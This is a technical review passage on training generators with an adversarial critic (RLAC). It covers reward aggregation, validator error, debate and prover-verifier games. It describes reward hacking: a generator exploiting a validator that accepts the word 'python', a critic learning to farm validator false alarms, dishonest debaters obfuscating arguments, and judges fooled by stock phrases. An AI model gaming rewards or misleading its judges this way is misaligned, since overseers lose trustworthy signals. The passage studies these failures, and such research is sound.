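| False claims in the text | Critic misses 70% of errors | Critic misses 5% of errors | Perfect critic |
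|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.03 | almost 0 | 0 |

The weak critic restores a graded signal, because a text with one error passes far more often than a text with ten. That signal disappears as the critic improves. The objective is therefore exact only with a perfect critic, but a struggling generator may learn more from a flawed one. Training both models together could keep them suitably matched, though this isn't guaranteed. The calculation also favors RLAC by assuming that the critic misses each error independently. A critic that never detects wrong dates gives full reward to a text whose only errors are ten wrong dates.

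Averages produce ties too. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) separates answers with equal point totals using a method from educational testing, in which passing some questions is stronger evidence of ability than passing others. The method estimates an answer's quality from which criteria the answer met, and uses the same estimates to choose which criteria to check when it can't check them all. RLAC also aims to reduce checking, but it looks for criteria the answer is likely to fail, while this method picks those that reveal the most about quality.

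### Impossible and trivial criteria

Criteria can conflict. A prompt might ask for a four-sentence biography of a scientist with forty prizes, and its rubric might require every prize by name and a readable style. If no answer can satisfy both, a strict minimum is 0 for every answer and the model learns nothing from the prompt, whereas an average still rewards progress on the other criteria. A trained critic makes this worse, because it can earn its reward every time by naming the impossible requirement. RLAC gives the critic no reward for a criterion that the validator marks invalid, but this doesn't exclude a valid requirement that no answer can meet. This objection is weaker in the two areas where Wu and colleagues tested RLAC, because true claims about a person cannot contradict each other, and neither can correct tests of the same program.

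A trivial criterion can also determine the whole reward. RLAC's critic receives 1 for any confirmed failure, whether it is a wrong middle initial or a wrong cause of death, so it will tend towards whichever is easier to find. This is acceptable under RLAC's definition of a correct answer, because the generator has to fix both eventually. A developer who cares more about the cause of death needs a different rule.

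A hard gate is the usual choice. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels each criterion essential or additional. The reward is a weighted sum over all criteria, but it drops to 0 if the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more essential criteria. The full system beat ordinary training with verifiable rewards by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 image-and-text benchmarks, but it also differs in other ways, so the gate's own contribution is unclear.

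Gates and minimums are sensitive to mistakes by the validator. If a validator wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, a text with thirty true claims fails at least one check 45% of the time, while its average score drops by only 0.02. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a flat weighted sum, a hard gate and a soft gate on three benchmarks in medicine, writing and law.

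| Model trained | Flat sum | Hard gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than no gate at all. Lv and colleagues attribute this to noisy judges, because one wrong verdict on a prerequisite cancels all the credit that depends on it. Their soft gate only reduces that credit. Suppose a judge is 90% confident that an answer uses evidence well, but only 40% confident in the facts on which the evidence depends. The flat sum gives 0.9 for the use of evidence, while a hard gate with a pass mark of 0.5 gives 0. The soft gate keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of the credit when the prerequisite fails. With $\lambda = 0.2$, their setting for a strong prerequisite, it gives $0.9 \times (0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2) = 0.47$. A strict rule seems much riskier when a language model judges the answer than when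 a program checks it.

### The worst case over several reward models

A minimum can also range over reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models $R_1, \dots, R_5$ on the same data with different random seeds, and compared three ways to combine their scores for an answer:

$$\text{mean: } \bar R = \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_i R_i \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i R_i \qquad \text{variance penalty: } \bar R - \lambda \,\mathrm{Var}(R_i)$$

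Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers by ensemble score, they saw no reward hacking with the worst case or the variance penalty, but they did see it with the mean when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the worst case and the variance penalty also needed a small penalty for drifting from the starting model to prevent reward hacking. A single reward model needed a drift penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

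Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion about taking the minimum score from several reward models. The minimum did worse than the alternatives overall, though differences between the rules were generally small, and the mean was usually best or close to it. No rule could correct an error that all the reward models shared. Answers in list format made up about 8% of the preference data but roughly half of one trained model's output, because the reward models all overrated them. Eisenstein and colleagues also had to change how they trained the reward models before taking the minimum made sense. When a reward model is trained only on comparisons, adding a constant to all its scores for a prompt doesn't change how it ranks the answers, so the lowest of five scores might only reflect the lowest constant.

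These results apply only indirectly to RLAC. Reward models in an ensemble all estimate the same quantity, so when they disagree, some of them are wrong, and taking the minimum may select the most pessimistic mistake. Criteria measure different things, so an answer can pass a check on a birthplace and fail one on a prize without either check being wrong. Taking the minimum is therefore better justified for criteria than for ensembles, provided that the validator is accurate.

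### Between the mean and the minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the mean and the minimum are the two ends of one formula. An adversary shifts weight towards the lower scores and pays a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original distribution. The resulting reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

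If eight of ten reward models give an answer 1 and the other two give it 0, the mean is 0.8. The formula gives 0.70 for $\beta = 1$, 0.32 for $\beta = 0.2$ and 0.08 for $\beta = 0.05$, approaching the minimum of 0 as $\beta$ shrinks. The variance penalty approximates this formula when $\beta$ is large, but at $\beta = 0.05$ it gives −0.8, which is lower than any of the ten scores. If claims replace the reward models, the same formula describes a critic penalized for drifting from its reference model. Hahami and colleagues consider the pure minimum suitable when a reward model could be wrong by any amount in some direction, but point out that it discards all information except the lowest score.

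Other recent papers define the worst case differently. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest of several reward estimates implied by DPO-trained models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) analyses the worst case over all reward-model parameters within a confidence region. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) guards against shifts in the training data. Its method improved most results on unfamiliar mathematics and code problems for two 8-billion-parameter models, but it gives no formal guarantee against worst-case safety failures.

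Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the worst-case reward with the worst-case regret, the gap between a policy and the best policy under the same reward:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi', r) - V(\pi, r)\Big]$$

Here $V(\pi, r)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ if $r$ is the true reward. Suppose a cautious answer is worth 0.3 under one plausible reward and 0.4 under another, and a bolder answer is worth 0.2 and 1.0. The worst-case reward favours the cautious answer, 0.3 against 0.2. The regret rule favours the bolder answer, because its regret is at most 0.1, while the cautious answer's could be as high as 0.6. Wang and colleagues report that their method is less over-pessimistic than standard robust optimisation and reduces reward hacking more than existing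 methods. They apply it to uncertain reward models, but the idea would also help with impossible criteria, because failing a requirement that no answer can meet adds no regret.

### The worst case over groups of people

People disagree about what a good answer is, so a developer can also maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed the objective

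$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\big[r_u(s,a)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$ and the last term penalises drift from the reference model. The algorithm sorts users into groups by their preferences and trains a reward model for each. At every step it then finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the generator to serve that group.

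Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that a single reward model cannot serve everyone. When trained on pooled preferences, it learns their weighted average, and the lower bound on a group's loss grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. In an experiment with two simulated groups, a single reward model predicted one group's preferences with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size and 42% when the other group was ten times larger. Across three pairs of groups, generators trained on ten-to-one data beat the starting model 45% to 46% of the time by the minority's standards. The max-min generator won 56% to 60% of the time by the same standards, without doing worse for the majority. The test used 50 prompts and GPT-4 as the judge, so smaller differences could be noise.

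MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over all answers before taking the minimum across groups. A generator can therefore score well by pleasing one group on some prompts and another group on others, whereas RLAC requires each answer to pass on its own. MaxMin-RLHF also needs a good reward model for every group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that it performs worse when one group supplies much less data than another, and got better results in almost all its experiments by letting the groups' reward models share what they have in common.

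John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, cited in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), is a well-known argument for adding up people's interests instead. It assumes that individuals and society both have consistent preferences over uncertain outcomes, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Only a sum of individual utilities fits these assumptions, so a defender of max-min has to reject one of them. The theorem has little force against RLAC, because criteria aren't people with interests to balance, and a false birthplace doesn't become acceptable when the other claims are true.

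*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) lists other rules for groups of users, including the Nash rule, which multiplies utilities, and leximin, which compares the worst-off users first and moves on to the next worst-off if they tie. Applied to pass-or-fail criteria, leximin would rank a flawless biography first, then one with a single false claim, then an equally long one with ten. This would answer the objection that a worst-case reward treats one error and ten alike, without letting success on easy criteria make up for failure on hard ones. But counting the failures requires checking every claim, which RLAC was designed to avoid.

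## Building the validator

For every objection the critic raises, the validator must decide whether it is a legitimate criterion for this answer and, if so, whether the answer fails it. Wu and colleagues reward the critic only when both are true. Their validator uses reference solutions that the generator and critic never see. A validator can raise a false alarm by rejecting an answer that meets the criterion, or make a miss by accepting an answer that fails it. Much of the literature calls a false alarm a false negative and a miss a false positive.

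### Checking a claim in a biography

For a biography, the validator first confirms that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the critic cited. It uses an entailment check, which tests whether one text follows from another. Without this step, the critic could win every round by inventing a false claim. If a biography correctly said that Einstein was born in Ulm, the critic could say it named New York, and a lookup would confirm that New York is wrong.

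Claims that pass go to a component of FActScore, a tool for measuring the factual precision of long texts. The component checks each claim against Wikipedia and returns true or false, which stops the critic from earning a reward by disputing a true claim. The critic also has to write a reason for its objection, but the two checks, as Wu and colleagues describe them, use only the claim and the sentence number, so a persuasive reason doesn't help it earn the reward.

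The critic's instructions limit the claim to eight words, which helps keep it to a single fact. But nothing seems to enforce the limit, since the trained critic's objection to the Amina Wadud biography is 15 words long. The validator may also mark a true claim as false if Wikipedia doesn't cover it. These false alarms are predictable, so a critic could learn to look for them.

### Running one input on two programs

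For code, the critic writes only a test input, either a function call or text for the program to read. Its instructions forbid stating the expected output, so it cannot fail a correct program by giving a wrong answer. The validator first runs a reference solution on the input. If the reference crashes or gives no well-defined output, the test is invalid, which blocks malformed inputs. Otherwise, the validator runs the generated program on the same input. The program fails if it crashes or its output differs from the reference's.

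In one example from Wu and colleagues, the task is to write a function that resizes a grid of pixels and fills any new area with empty ones. The generated program returned a blank grid of the right size. Before training, the critic proposed enlarging an empty grid, for which a blank result is correct. After training, it proposed enlarging a filled 2×2 grid to 3×3. This exposes the bug if the reference keeps the four filled pixels, but if the reference has the same bug, the outputs match and the program passes.

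The quality of the references therefore matters a great deal. The training dataset, AceCode-87K, has none, so Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write solutions and kept those that passed the dataset's own tests. They report a pass rate of 99.7%, but a smaller share of the references may be correct, because GPT-4o wrote the tests and they acknowledge that some are faulty. A good critic also looks for unusual inputs, which are the ones the original tests are most likely to have missed. Established benchmarks contain faulty references too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of validator errors, cites a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used coding benchmark, are wrong.

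The model that wrote the references was also the generator in one experiment, so the references and the generated code might share bugs. Wu and colleagues repeated that experiment with references from GPT-4o. The average score across the coding benchmarks was 56.5, compared with 56.6 with Qwen's references and 55.1 before training. The gain therefore probably doesn't depend on using the same model for both. The experiment doesn't show how accurate the references have to be, because both sets had passed the same imperfect tests and Wu and colleagues report no error rate for either.

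### How a critic magnifies false alarms

If the validator wrongly rejects 2% of correct claims and its errors are independent, a biography with 30 correct claims has a $1 - 0.98^{30}$ chance of failing at least one check, which is the 45% mentioned earlier. A critic that always finds these false alarms therefore fails the biography 45% of the time, whereas a single check chosen at random fails it only 2% of the time. The table repeats this calculation for other false-alarm rates. All of these figures are calculated, not measured in RLAC.

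| False-alarm rate per claim | Average over 30 true claims | Flawless texts that the best critic defeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 3% |
| 0.5% | 0.995 | 14% |
| 2% | 0.98 | 45% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 79% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 96% |

If the validator overlooks each false claim 10% of the time, independently, it will miss both errors in a text with two false claims only 1% of the time. Selecting the worst criterion therefore amplifies false alarms but reduces the effect of independent misses, so a developer who has to choose should probably prefer a validator that misses some errors to one that raises false alarms. This doesn't apply to errors the validator misses consistently. If it always accepts wrong dates, the critic gets no reward for pointing them out, and the generator can fill its texts with them.

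In this example, a real critic would make between 2% and 45% of the flawless texts fail, depending on whether it can predict the validator's errors. It can't learn to find random errors, but it can learn patterns, such as the validator rejecting any claim about a person's early career that isn't in Wikipedia. Training encourages the critic to learn these patterns because false alarms earn full reward.

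This problem probably gets worse as the generator improves. If a text contains two false claims and 28 true ones, a validator that catches every false claim but also wrongly rejects 2% of true ones would reject 2.56 claims on average, and 22% of those rejections would be false alarms. Once only one text in five contains a false claim, the share of false alarms rises to 75%. The critic would then learn mostly from the validator's mistakes, and the generator would learn to avoid true statements that the validator tends to reject.

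Requiring a second validator to confirm each rejection reduces false alarms and adds little computation, since the second check runs only after a rejection. If both validators have a 2% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, the combined rate falls to 0.04%, and the best critic defeats only 1.2% of flawless texts. However, more false claims get through, since two validators that each miss 10% of them will together miss 19%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a similar method in mathematics, where a small language model reviews answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. Combined with a correction to the training update, this gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward, according to Gupta and Joshi. The validators' errors may not be independent, though. The survey also cites a study in which nine leading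 models, acting as judges, were worth only about two independent votes.

### How much error training can tolerate

Wu and colleagues tested the validator's importance by replacing its verdicts with random ones. Training Qwen3-4B this way on eight-sentence biographies gave a FActScore of 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619 and far below the full method's 0.817. They conclude that noisy validation destabilises training. However, the 0.012 drop from the untrained model is small, given that the standard deviation across three runs was 0.006 for that model and 0.016 for RLAC. The experiment shows that RLAC needs a working validator, but because random verdicts contain no information, it doesn't show how well RLAC would work with a validator that errs 2% or 10% of the time.

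Theory offers a way to connect the two cases. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied GRPO with a validator that makes random errors. The important quantity in their analysis is

$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

which is 1 for a perfect validator and 0 for random verdicts. If $p$ is the probability that the generator writes a wrong answer, their model of training is

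$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive, take over if it is negative, and show no systematic change if it is 0. In this model, errors slow the training but don't change where it ends. Experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems confirmed the turning point at 0. Real runs stop after a fixed budget, however, so slower learning still costs accuracy. At $J = 0.3$, Gupta and Joshi report, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses, against 20.8 with a clean validator.

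$J$ can also describe a critic and validator working together. With the best critic and a 2% false-alarm rate, flawless 30-claim texts pass 55% of the time and faulty ones never pass, so $J$ is about 0.55. Training should still go in the right direction, though more slowly. With a 10% rate, $J$ is only 0.04, barely better than random verdicts, so a validator that is right about 90% of true claims could be nearly useless when paired with a strong enough critic. These figures assume the best critic, so they are an upper limit on the damage from false alarms. The theory covers GRPO, whereas Wu and colleagues trained with DPO.

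Experiments without a critic are more reassuring. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and reversed some of the test results. When they reversed the results for all the answers to a prompt, in up to 20% of cases, the average score stayed within one point of the clean run's 89.0. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a loss of more than one point is possible.

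The pattern of the errors also mattered. At a 10% error rate, reversing the test results for whole groups of answers gave a best score of 89.1, while reversing results individually gave 85.4, although few runs support the comparison. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of the update for that prompt, but the correct updates from other prompts outweigh the reversed ones. Individual errors distort the comparison between answers within a group. RLAC is probably closer to the second pattern, because the critic picks a different claim in each answer. Plesner and colleagues also had language models predict the test results instead of running the tests. Training reached 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter validator and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter one, each in a single run.

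All the deliberate errors in that study were random and changed each time a prompt came up. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that follow a rule. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and gave the validator a specific flaw in each run. When it rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format, and training was only delayed. When it accepted answers that were close to correct, accuracy stalled because nearly every answer earned full reward by about step 50. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean validator. Very few answers contained the word at first, so the validator's initial error rate did not predict this collapse.

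In these experiments, systematic misses were dangerous, but systematic false alarms were fairly harmless. An adversarial critic could make those false alarms more harmful. A generator that faces a fixed checker can drop a format that gets rejected, but a critic would keep searching for other things that the validator wrongly rejects. None of these studies included such a critic, so the effect is still unmeasured.

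With an adversarial critic, the validator's error rate should be measured on the claims the critic selects, not on randomly chosen ones. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a validator's errors on the trained model's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training. Checking a hundred confirmed failures by hand late in a run would show whether the critic has shifted to false alarms.

### When the validator is a language model

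Many criteria can't be checked against an encyclopedia entry or a reference program. For example, a language model usually has to judge whether an essay answers its strongest objection. Such judges err more than 2% of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite a weak judge of medical rubrics with a false-alarm rate of 6.8% and a miss rate of 10.3%. At that false-alarm rate, the best critic could defeat 88% of flawless answers that are graded on 30 criteria.

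Judges can also be manipulated. In another study in the survey, answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase fooled Llama-3-70B about 81% of the time on average, and o1, a reasoning model, 6% of the time. We do not yet know whether the judge in this kind of validator can settle objections from a critic more capable than itself.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed an early solution. Two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The approach rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which the paper supports with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can only check finished answers can handle problems in the class NP. With one answer and one objection, the judge can handle a larger class, and with many rounds of debate, a much larger one called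 PSPACE. RLAC corresponds to the case with one objection, since the generator needs an answer that no objection can defeat.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only a few pixels, while two debaters saw the whole image. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. From six random pixels the judge identified 59.4% of the digits, but with debate the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The rules helped the honest debater by barring lies about pixels and making the liar commit to one false digit in advance. Without that commitment, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. RLAC similarly limits its critic, which cannot misquote the biography and has to commit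 to a single claim.

Verbal arguments are harder to check than pixels. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a case so long and complicated that the honest side has no short rebuttal. A critic could mislead a judge that reads its reasoning in the same way.

Prover-verifier games train the judge as well as the model it judges. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, they trained a small verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then trained a larger prover to convince the verifier, with correct solutions in a helpful role and incorrect ones in a sneaky role. Each new verifier also trained on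 solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.

The verifiers became harder to fool. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Verifiers with a thousandth remained open to some attacks until round 4. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. People who had 45 seconds per solution got better at judging the helpful prover's work but worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors.

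The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this drop in accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check. Both designs need correct answers to train the verifier, and open-ended tasks often lack them.

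*LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) presents CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of code for human reviewers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites it among the evidence that such critiques help people find flaws, but notes that critics also invent problems. An invented bug can mislead a reviewer who trusts the critique. In RLAC, the critic normally gets no reward for inventing one, because the validator runs the program to check.

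Elasky and colleagues also provide the most direct test of whether a weak judge can use a stronger critic. A strong model proposes a solution, a critic of the same strength agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the judge sees only what the proposer writes. They scored the judgements using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

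| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the objection for itself. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in false alarms. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. Further rounds of argument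 made no measurable difference, which supports RLAC's use of a single objection. However, five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

These results are encouraging for model validators, but the critics were free to agree with the proposer and weren't trained to win. In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so the judges had largely adopted the critics' opinions. RLAC's critic has to object to every answer and earns a reward whenever the validator agrees. A judge that adopted such a critic's opinions would reject good answers. Earlier debate experiments point to the same risk. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges did worse with one adviser than with two opposing ones when the single adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time. With human advisers, many errors arose because the adviser obscured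 the relevant evidence.

A developer who must use a model as the validator can reduce this risk by copying RLAC's biography check. The judge should receive the disputed claim and the passage it comes from, without the critic's reasoning, and should gather its own evidence. The judge then loses some of the help that Elasky and colleagues measured, because a critic's counterexample can show a weak judge where to look. For code, the critic can still pass on its counterexample as an input, which the judge can run without trusting the critic.

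## Training the generator and the critic

RLAC trains in rounds. Wu and colleagues describe them in Algorithm 1, which leaves a few details to the implementer.

### One round

Let $K$ be the number of answers per prompt and $N$ the number of objections per answer. A round then has these steps:

1. For each prompt, sample $K$ answers from the generator.
2. For each answer, sample $N$ objections from the critic, which reads the prompt and the answer.
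3. Send every objection to the validator. The outcome is a confirmed failure, a satisfied criterion or an invalid objection.
4. Build the generator's pairs. Within each prompt, prefer an answer that passed over an answer that failed.
5. Build the critic's pairs. Within each answer, prefer a confirmed failure over an objection that was satisfied or invalid.
6. Update both models on their pairs for several steps.
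7. Make the updated models the new reference models, and start the next round.

Step 2 needs random sampling. If the critic always wrote its most probable objection, all $N$ objections would be identical and step 5 would produce no pairs. An invalid objection should not count against the answer, or the generator would lose reward for claims it never made.

Anyone implementing the printed pseudocode has to fix two lines. The pseudocode never copies the newly trained weights back into the model that writes the next round's answers, so a literal implementation would throw away each round's training. It also stores the verdicts on the critic's objections but not the objections, which the critic needs for training.

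It is also unclear whether the generator and the critic are trained on the same objections. The pseudocode draws one objection per answer to reward the generator and a separate set of $N$ to train the critic, but the appendix describes answers that pass or fail all $N$ checks. Judging by the reported number of validator calls, both models are probably trained on the same four objections per answer. With 120 training topics, ten answers per topic and four objections per answer, a round takes 4,800 calls. The four main biography runs used 38,400, 48,000, 57,600 and 76,800 calls, which is exactly 8, 10, 12 and 16 rounds. With an extra objection per answer, a round would take 6,000 calls, and only one of the four totals is a multiple of 6,000.

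Algorithm 1 also gathers all its data before it updates either model, so the two updates can't influence each other within a round and could run at the same time. In the simple game with $x$ and $y$, this corresponds more closely to simultaneous steps, which spiral outwards, than to alternating ones. To alternate, a developer would update the generator first, sample a second batch of answers from the updated generator, and then train the critic on that batch.

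### The two losses

The generator minimises the DPO loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{(a^+,a^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid s)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right)\right] \tag{5}$$

Here $a^+$ is the preferred answer to prompt $s$ and $a^-$ the rejected one. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the generator from the start of the round. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since then. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. A larger $\beta$ lets the loss fall after a smaller change in the probabilities, which keeps the model closer to the reference.

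The critic's loss has the same form, but its context includes the answer. Let $\rho(c) = \pi_c(c\mid s,a)\,/\,\pi_{c,\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid s,a)$ be an objection's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the round. Averaged over all the critic's pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\log\rho(c^+) - \log\rho(c^-)\big)\Big)\Big] \tag{6}$$

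Here $c^+$ is an objection that exposed a real failure and $c^-$ is one that did not. Both objections in a pair must concern the same answer.

At the start of a round, model and reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.626. It falls by the same amount if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two fractions. The loss can therefore fall without preferred answers becoming more common. It also returns to 0.693 whenever the reference models are reset, so comparing it across rounds is a poor measure of progress.

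### A worked round

The following outcomes are invented. The prompt is to write a four-sentence biography of Marie Curie. The generator writes five answers instead of ten, to keep the table short, and the critic raises four objections to each.

| Answer | False claims in it | Verdicts on the disputed claims | Label for the generator | Pairs for the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Born in Kraków | false, true, false, not in text | rejected | 4 |
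| 2 | None | true, true, true, not in text | preferred | 0 |
| 3 | Her 1911 Nobel Prize was in physics | true, true, true, true | preferred | 0 |
| 4 | Discovered uranium; died in Warsaw | false, false, false, false | rejected | 0 |
| 5 | Shared the 1903 prize with Einstein | true, true, false, true | rejected | 3 |

Two preferred and three rejected answers give the generator six pairs if the implementation uses every combination. The three pairs that rank answer 2 higher are correct. The pair that ranks answer 3 above answer 4 is defensible, since answer 3 has one error and answer 4 has two. The other two pairs rank answer 3 above answers 1 and 5, but all three answers have one error, so the generator learns nothing useful about accuracy from these pairs. Training works only if the useful pairs outweigh such pairs over many prompts.

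The critic gets seven pairs, all from answers 1 and 5. In one pair, the context is the prompt plus answer 1, the preferred objection disputes the claim that she was born in Kraków, and the rejected objection disputes a true statement about her 1903 prize. If both confirmed failures for answer 1 are about Kraków, four of the seven pairs come from the same error, so a developer may want to remove duplicates.

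The critic learns nothing from answer 4 because every objection succeeded, and nothing from answer 3 because none did. Answer 3 is more worrying, since the critic missed a real error there. The critic can only learn to raise an objection that it already raises occasionally, so longer training won't help it catch a kind of error it never mentions. If each objection has a 1% chance of disputing the 1911 prize, and all ten answers in a full-sized batch contain that mistake, there is about a 33% chance that at least one of the forty objections mentions it.

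### What the critic learns

The two objections to the Amina Wadud biography illustrate the critic's progress. The untrained critic denied that she is a prominent scholar based in the United States but offered no alternative fact. After training, the critic disputed the mention of a mosque in the sixth sentence and gave a specific alternative, the church hall.

If one critic had produced both objections in the same round, they would have formed a pair for equation 6. Both dispute claims that the biography makes, but the first claim is true and the second gets the location wrong, so the second objection should win. Training on thousands of such pairs presumably teaches the critic to pass over broad descriptions and check details such as places, dates and "firsts", where language models often make mistakes.

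Training probably doesn't teach the critic many new facts. Its instructions are to rely on its existing knowledge, and the training set covers only 120 topics, with 50 others held back for testing. The critic also starts from the same model as the generator. Its advantage would then come from using that shared knowledge to check a finished sentence, which can be easier than writing an accurate one. One example isn't enough to establish how often this works.

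The trained critic also missed an error in the fourth sentence, which describes Wadud as a professor at the University of Durham, although she spent much of her career at Virginia Commonwealth University. Under equation 6, the critic would earn the same reward for flagging this error as for the one it found, regardless of which is more serious. Drawing several samples from the critic is useful because another sample may catch the error this one missed.

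### How many answers and how many objections

Wu and colleagues used $K = 10$ and $N = 4$ for biographies, and $K = 8$ and $N = 2$ for code. The values of $K$ follow the earlier methods they compared against, FactTune-FS for biographies and AceCoder for code. They chose a larger $N$ for biographies because biographies contain many kinds of claim and the training set is small, so more objections help the critic explore. For code, two objections per program already gave plenty of pairs, because there were about 2,000 problems and the tests gave definite results. They don't report comparing different values, so these are sensible starting points rather than tuned settings.

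More answers per prompt make it likelier that at least one passes and one fails. If each answer passes independently with probability $p$, the chance of getting both is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

| Pass rate | 4 samples | 8 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 84% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 59% | 83% | 89% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 19% | 34% | 40% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 4% | 8% | 10% |

At a pass rate of 0.4, nearly every prompt yields a pair for training the generator. At 0.05, about 60% of prompts yield none, although the run still computes all their answers, objections and checks.

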